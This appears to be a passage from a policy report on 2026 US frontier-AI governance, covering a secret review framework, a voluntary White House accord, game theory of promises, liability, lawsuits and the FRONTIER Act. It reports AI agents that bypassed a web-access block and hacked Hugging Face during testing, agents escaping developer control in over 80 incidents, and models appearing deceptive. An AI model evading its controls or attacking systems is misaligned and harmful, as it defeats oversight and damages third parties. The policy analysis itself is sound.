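Trump's order gave federal agencies 60 days to design the early-access scheme. It was to work as follows:

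1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered.
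3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early, partly so that it can help to protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. It also does not require developers to fix problems that government testers find, or to wait for the testers' conclusions.

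The 30-day period was a compromise. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Because the 30 days are a maximum, a developer could offer the government a single day and still be taking part.

The order selects models by what they can do, which avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, since a small model that is good at hacking would be covered. But the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. And because the criteria are classified, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal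 standards.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published hacking benchmark could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons do not apply to the rules about who reviews a model, for how long and with what result, but the White House kept those secret too. It said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

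On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that they were still discussing whether to hold another meeting to settle details, so it was unclear whether the text was final. The White House had also not put a single department or official in charge of AI oversight.

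*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The article notes that these models were not yet as capable as the best American ones, which makes the exemption easier to defend. But if open models catch up, early review would be most valuable for them, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

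On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and signatories from the left and right included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. But they argued that early access to such powerful technology could become a power to deny it to the public, and that citizens could not hold officials to account for a process they could not see. They added that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules.

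The letter's signatories also wrote that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. Many of these developers did not need to prepare for a review because open-weight models were exempt, but a small company with a closed model would have had to guess at rules that its larger rivals had read.

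The day after the letter, CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished. This secrecy weakens the argument that voluntary schemes let people try out a rule before it becomes law, because only the participants could learn from the trial, and they had a stake in the result.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September is a public text, and the companies did more to shape it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, traces it to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. After talking to Johnson, Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before Trump's lunch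 for technology executives, where the companies agreed to it.

The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in words quoted by Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
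2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

According to the text, turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but the companies commit to them regardless. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

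Trump signed with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The scheme was meant for the whole industry, so it started without two of the largest companies it was supposed to cover. Microsoft had already agreed to let CAISI examine its models, so the lack of a signature does not mean that it rejects every outside check.

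Deutscher observes that the signatories already followed several of the recommendations. Leading developers had internal controls, but these did not always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to block its web access. The accord therefore improves most on existing practice through the internal team, the auditor and the board committee, which could discover when a control fails in use.

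The auditor's position is still weak. The company hires it, and it sends its reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord contains no penalties and does not state what must happen if the auditor concludes that a model is unsafe. Its architects also had an interest in light regulation. Meta and Nvidia, along with Microsoft, had reportedly already argued against early restrictions on models themselves because they thought open models improved competition and security. None of the accord's four layers restricts the publication of model weights.

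The September text had no timetable, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on one when they met on 3 December. The commitments and dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, are:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
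| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. But the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish its work, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before its auditor had found anything. The companies also only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

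### A promise between two companies

A simple game shows when such promises are likely to last. Suppose two rival AI companies have promised to delay each release for careful testing. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one breaks it, that company reaches customers first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both break it, each gets 2. In the table, company A's payoff comes first.

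| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks the promise | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break their promises and get 2, although each would have had 3 if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the race to the bottom.

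Now suppose that a company caught breaking the promise loses 1.5, perhaps because customers leave or staff resign. If others detect a breach with probability q, the expected penalty is 1.5q. Keeping the promise is better only if this exceeds the gain of 1:

1.5q > 1, so q > 2/3

If outsiders catch four breaches in five, a company that breaks its promise while its rival keeps its own can expect 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by keeping the promise. If they catch only half, it can expect 3.25, more than it would get by keeping the promise. Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. A penalty of 4 would deter a breach if outsiders caught slightly more than one in four, but a penalty below 1 would not, even if they caught every breach.

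Amodei's race to the top also rewards companies for keeping the promise. If recruits and customers give a careful company a benefit worth 0.5, the expected penalty has to cover only the remaining 0.5, and the required detection rate falls from two in three to one in three. If they notice the company's care only half the time, the expected reward is 0.25 and the required rate is one in two. The race to the top can therefore make weak enforcement sufficient, but only for practices that outsiders can see.

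Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its promise until it catches the other breaking theirs, then stops keeping it for good. A company that is certain to be caught gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If breaches are detected only half the time, it must value the next round at least two-thirds as much. A company that expects one of the next few models to decide the whole race would value later rounds much less, so the threat of losing a rival's cooperation would have little effect on it.

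The game also allows a company only to keep or break its promise. In a voluntary scheme, a company can withdraw its promise or never make one, and so avoid the penalty for cheating. The penalty works only if a company also loses something by withdrawing. Developers outside the scheme make withdrawal harder to deter, because a careful company gets a payoff of only 1 against a rival that never promised anything.

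The game's payoffs are invented, and it leaves out some of the reasons real companies have for care, such as the damage an accident would do to their own business. Only their record can show how often they keep their promises. But the game helps identify what a voluntary scheme needs: a promise specific enough to break, someone able to notice a breach, and consequences serious enough to matter. The accord's dated commitments meet the first two conditions. Its "minimum internal standards" meet them less well, since each company could set its own minimum so low that it would be hard to fall short. The accord relies on reputation, the market and the government's displeasure to punish a breach.

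### When a voluntary scheme is hard to refuse

Companies may fear the government's displeasure enough that a voluntary framework is hard to refuse. A few days before the June framework was due, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary as an open question. Ropes & Gray had warned companies that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A company that stays out may look careless beside its rivals, and officials may pressure it informally. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not address what happens to a developer that declines, which leaves agencies room to create incentives, for example through government contracts.

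Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the administration was running a system of "soft compliance," in which a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The government had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

For supporters of voluntary commitments, this pressure partly answers the objection that promises cannot be enforced. In the game, companies have more to lose by breaking a promise or leaving the scheme, even without a new law. But the pressure also removes some of what made the voluntary approach attractive. A company cannot safely abandon a practice that has failed, because officials might treat the change as defiance. It also cannot easily tell what officials expect while the framework is secret.

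Under a licensing law, a developer would at least know which authority decides, and legislators could require published criteria and a right of appeal. The June order's denial of any licensing power does not give developers the same protection. That part of the order cannot serve as the legal basis for a licence, but agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls they used against Anthropic.

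## The case for waiting for evidence before making rules

People who distrust both licensing and company promises would rely mainly on existing law for now, such as the export controls that already apply to AI companies. They doubt that anyone knows enough about frontier models to write good rules in advance, and they see little reason to trust what companies say about their own safety. They would make companies pay for the harm they cause, punish those that mislead the public, and strengthen society's defences while evidence accumulates. A middle group would write rules now but have them take effect only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability.

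### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known statement of this position, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" by comparison with electricity and the internet, which changed daily life enormously but took decades to do so.

They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. AI methods have improved very quickly, but the later stages can go only as fast as organisations change. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. In slides presenting the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product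 is useful.

On this view, harm also depends on how people use a model. One of the essay's examples is a tool that the medical-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Misuse raises a similar difficulty, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling something or phishing for passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on spam filters, browsers and staff training to stop the attack when it arrives.

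They call their general policy resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes finding and patching software flaws before hackers exploit them, and screening DNA orders and preparing for pandemics to guard against engineered pathogens. They prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", which tries to keep powerful models in few hands, because methods for building these models spread and restrictions must keep tightening. If everyone depends on a few approved models, a single flaw can also affect everyone.

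Narayanan and Kapoor support some early rules, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reads their essay as a case against aggressive safety laws such as the vetoed S.B. 1047, but notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

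Better models do not by themselves refute Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, objects to readers who adopted the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The thesis concerns how fast AI changes society, so one weak model does not support it, and by the same reasoning the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute it. But in a joint statement of November 2025 with contributors to "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if built and deployed in the near future.

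### Early rules and the wrong target

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company published the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Legislators who had acted that spring would probably have restricted text generators far weaker than the ones people now use for free, and would not have thought of agents that break into websites. OpenAI's precaution did little damage because the company could drop it, but a statute is harder to repeal.

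Even Amodei, arguing for binding tests in June 2026, conceded that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main dangers. But the risk that a law will address the wrong danger depends on the kind of rule. Legislators have to predict a kind of misuse before they can require a test for it, while a duty to report serious incidents covers even those that nobody predicted.

### The argument from competition with China

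Delaying American developers may also give China an advantage, which Trump reportedly worried about before the White House withdrew its draft order in May. If Chinese developers do not wait too, the same dangerous capabilities may arrive a little later from companies that are not subject to American law.

People can hold this view while rejecting Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, calls their picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their means of attack.

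The larger the United States' lead in AI, the more delay it could accept. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and a 90-day review more than two-fifths.

The effect of a rule also depends on which activity it delays. If every model reaches the public 30 days late but the developer keeps working in the meantime, the whole series of releases is delayed by only 30 days. If the developer must also wait before using each model to build the next, the delays add up. Four successive waits of 60 days come to about eight months, longer than the average lead. The argument from China is therefore much stronger against a rule that slows development than against a short test before release.

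Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also weakens the argument. If a country benefits from AI mainly by using it widely, having the best model a few months before its rivals matters less than how well its companies and public services use AI. That lead matters more in cyber conflict, where a small team can use a new capability immediately.

### Liability, regulators and consumer law

Under liability law, a company that carelessly causes harm pays the victims. American courts often define carelessness with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the reduction in the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the loss, L:

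B < p·L

Legislators do not have to choose the precautions, so the law does not go out of date when the technology changes. The developer, who knows the model best, has a reason to find the cheapest way to make it safe.

This incentive fails for very large harms. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm, so omitting it would be negligent. But a company that can pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million, so it would do better financially without the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were able to pay. Anthropic told investors in November that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive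 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Sector regulators can act before anyone is hurt. The US Food and Drug Administration already reviews diagnostic software that uses AI, and it knows far more about hospitals than a general AI agency would. But it has no authority over an AI model until someone uses it in a medical product. No sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that its developer is still testing.

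Consumer protection law reaches more widely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which mislead customers about something that matters to them, and against unfair ones. An unfair practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is harmed. However, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company disobeys.

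### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, requesting marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what it did.

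On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can already compel a company to hand over evidence, which no voluntary scheme can do. Its power over the underlying conduct is less certain. A deception case requires a misleading claim, so a company that promises little about safety faces less legal risk than one that promises a lot and falls short. That could discourage the public commitments on which self-regulation depends. An unfairness case requires injury to consumers, and the best-known incident of the summer may not qualify because it was an attack on another company during internal testing.

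The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious of the case for new rules. He said AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

### Lawsuits against AI developers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents over two and a half days. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a much older doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it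 lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A court could reach a far larger figure by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The court order Bonta seeks could matter more, since it could force OpenAI to change how it tests future models. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

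Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits had asked for much more when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to forbid the companies to develop or deploy more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching such systems, according to EconoTimes's *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

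This suit stretches existing law much further than Bonta's. No American statute forbids recursive self-improvement by name, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that a general ban on unfair business practices already covers it. Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. If they won, a court without technical staff would have to decide which models count as more capable, and the ruling would limit development without a vote in any legislature. Regulating through existing law is therefore not necessarily light or predictable.

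Lawsuits can affect companies before any verdict. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, as Bot Mutiny notes. But the lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because on the day Florida filed, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over poor safety test results.

Developers can also face lawsuits under existing law for being cautious. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public agreement to slow down illegally restrains competition. Without new legislation, developers may have to defend themselves against lawsuits both for going too fast and for agreeing to slow down.

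### Rules that wait for a trigger

The if-then commitments in many safety frameworks let people write rules without first agreeing on how large the risks are, as Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his version, a developer whose model reaches the trigger capability must delay deployment until the promised safeguards are ready. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the trigger soon can accept such a rule, because it would place no burden on developers until one did. Most discussion in 2024 concerned voluntary versions, but a law could have the same structure.

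Here is how one trigger might work, with invented numbers:

1. Regulators define the capability as substantial help for novices in making a biological weapon. They set the trigger at a rise of more than five percentage points in the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task.
2. Testers ask the model questions that specialists can answer. If the model does far worse than the specialists, testing stops there.
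3. Otherwise, the testers run a trial. One hundred novices attempt the task with the internet alone, and another hundred also use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Five succeed in the first group and 20 in the second.
4. The testers allow for chance. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24. The whole interval lies above five, so the model has reached the trigger.
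5. The developer must now filter dangerous requests, protect the weights from theft, and refrain from publishing them. It may offer the model to the public once outside testers have tried and failed to get past the filter.

Suppose that only eight novices succeed with a second model's help. The difference is three percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 10, so the trial has shown neither danger nor safety. The developer can release the model without the safeguards if the regulator must prove danger, but not if the developer must rule it out. Ten times as many volunteers, with the same success rates, would narrow the interval only to between about 0.8 and 5.2, which still includes values above the trigger. Even with if-then rules, legislators would therefore still have to choose between precaution and waiting by deciding who has the burden of proof. The developers who added biological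 safeguards in 2025 had taken on that burden themselves.

A second difficulty is that people may move the trigger once a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, and development has continued. The post proposes honouring those imagined commitments now by pausing. That would demand much more than Karnofsky's version, which lets developers proceed once they have the right safeguards. Still, the criticism is a good reason to write the trigger into law before a model approaches it.

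Governor Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing S.B. 1047, and a group led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li wrote it. They counted simulations, tests and experience with other technologies as evidence, along with harm that has already occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

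They also drew a lesson from the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the harm from smoking. Evidence does not come out on its own if the people who hold it prefer to keep it quiet. OpenAI, for example, allegedly had 80 incidents but made 27 public disclosures. The group recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and S.B. 53 later turned parts of this advice into law.

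### Whether the cyber evidence is already enough

The cyber capabilities of AI models in 2026 are the first serious test of how much evidence this position requires. Anthropic gave a few large technology companies early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and by December UK AISI had reported that OpenAI's newest models could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged policymakers, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the models' makers should not govern them alone.

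Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That casts doubt on how exceptional Mythos was, but it also means a second developer had reached a similar level.

Under Karnofsky's standard, the capability itself is enough to require safeguards, and test results also count under the California group's standard. Narayanan and Kapoor would also want to know whether attackers can use the capability to cause serious damage despite existing defences. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence. The agents entered a real company's systems, but Hugging Face found that they had accessed only five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

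The attack still fits poorly with a theory in which harm comes after deployment and adoption is slow. The agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, before anyone had released a product. Criminals can also adopt a hacking tool without the approvals and retraining that slow adoption in a hospital.

One possible reply is that this was an ordinary failure. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. If he is right, courts can treat the case much as they would treat one against a chemical company that stored explosives carelessly. But he sued almost four months after the attack, and courts would be just as late in responding to a much worse one.

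The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answers a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies release. It describes the drawbacks of such restrictions, proposes ways to improve resilience without them, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a serious problem for the case against restrictions, because software stays vulnerable until someone pays to find and fix its flaws. Where governments have not funded resilience, leaving a model unrestricted means relying on the weaker defences that already exist.

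## The case for building government capacity first and licensing private auditors

Waiting for evidence only works if the government can act competently once it has that evidence. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that the US government could. He wants it to start preparing now, before deciding how strictly to regulate. A related proposal would have the government license private auditors to do most of the technical checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have put both ideas into draft legislation.

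### Bullock's five steps

In July 2026 Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gave the argument in five steps:

1. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If so, serious regulation may be necessary.
3. The federal government would almost certainly have to carry it out. It has far more expertise and money than any state, and it is the only body that the country can realistically trust with high-stakes national security work.
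4. No institution can learn to do complex regulatory work in days or even months.
5. The government should therefore start building its expertise and regulatory capacity as soon as possible.

Bullock illustrates what happens without preparation with the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model in June. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw it for everyone. Bullock objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. He does not say whether the model was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing it.

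The first two steps are only claims that something might happen, so even someone who expects AI to change society slowly could accept them. The conclusion depends most on the fourth step, which is plausible because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take a long time. But it also depends on skills learned on today's models still being useful for later ones. If testing methods change with every generation of models, an agency will have to keep relearning its job, although it will still be better placed than an agency with no testers.

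### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026) make the same case at greater length in *Radical Optionality*. They use "optionality" to mean keeping as many good responses available as possible while nobody knows which one will be needed. They distinguish building the ability to regulate from regulating. A government builds that ability when it hires engineers who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and it regulates when it forbids the release of a model that fails the test. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of building the ability, while regulation can also slow down the companies.

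Their programme includes:

- public disclosure of companies' safety policies, and confidential reports to the government on more sensitive matters
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law
- faster government hiring, better pay and perhaps a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies
- government testing of models, and support for independent evaluators
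- definitions that an agency can update without a new law

S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the definition of which models were covered much faster than the legislature could.

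A company that must file reports is already partly regulated, so the line between preparing to regulate and regulating is blurred. Winter and Bullock answer that the burden of reporting is tiny. Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department once every few months. Audits would be a bigger burden, and Winter and Bullock treat them as the next step once reporting works.

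They think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted. Suppose an agency costs $100 million a year for three years and has a 5% chance of being needed. It pays for itself if a competent response would be worth at least $6 billion more than an improvised one ($300 million ÷ 0.05). The disasters Bullock has in mind would cost much more than that. But this comparison does not justify unlimited spending, because skilled people are scarcer than money. An agency that hires its testers away from independent evaluators may add little testing overall.

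Officials who gain new powers may also use them where they aren't needed. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument for the newsletter *AI Frontiers*, admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new powers. He and Winter chose not to recommend wider emergency powers for this reason. They prefer skills such as safety testing, which help a government protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them.

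### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

Even a well-funded agency might not keep up with the developers. To address this, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed to achieve the outcome.

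Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) presents regulatory markets as infrastructure for producing and applying rules, rather than as the rules themselves. This is close to Bullock's idea of preparation. Regulatory markets also need a capable government because, as Winter and Bullock point out, somebody competent has to license the private regulators and notice when they do bad work.

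Hadfield and her colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, developed the version now before Congress. It relies on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the government licenses to judge whether a developer manages its risks adequately. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026, included such a scheme. CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, with $100 million a year in authorised funding.

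On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It moves the licensing power from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, and drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers. Although the bill grew out of a plea for government capacity, it provides no funding to staff the licensing office for its demanding new work. The only fees it authorises are for running a register of developers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical work.

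### How a licensed audit would work

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
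| Very large | Over three years, has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier |

The compliance auditor, who does not need a licence, checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, but only about five companies are likely to need a verifier.

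The Under Secretary licenses verifiers. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

The developer chooses and hires the verifier, so the developer would presumably also pay, although the bill does not state this outright. The bill forbids developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the results. The part on verifiers has no such ban and leaves the matter to future conflict-of-interest rules.

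The verifier examines the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that the company uses only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hadfield, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), compared verification under the June draft to a crash test, but crash tests are not made easier for more useful cars. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that its model's medical benefits justify a higher chance of disaster, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

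**Who sees the result, and when.** Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's filter often fails to block requests for help with pathogens. The process would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must report at least every six months.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
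3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can read the full report on request. The public cannot obtain it under freedom of information law.

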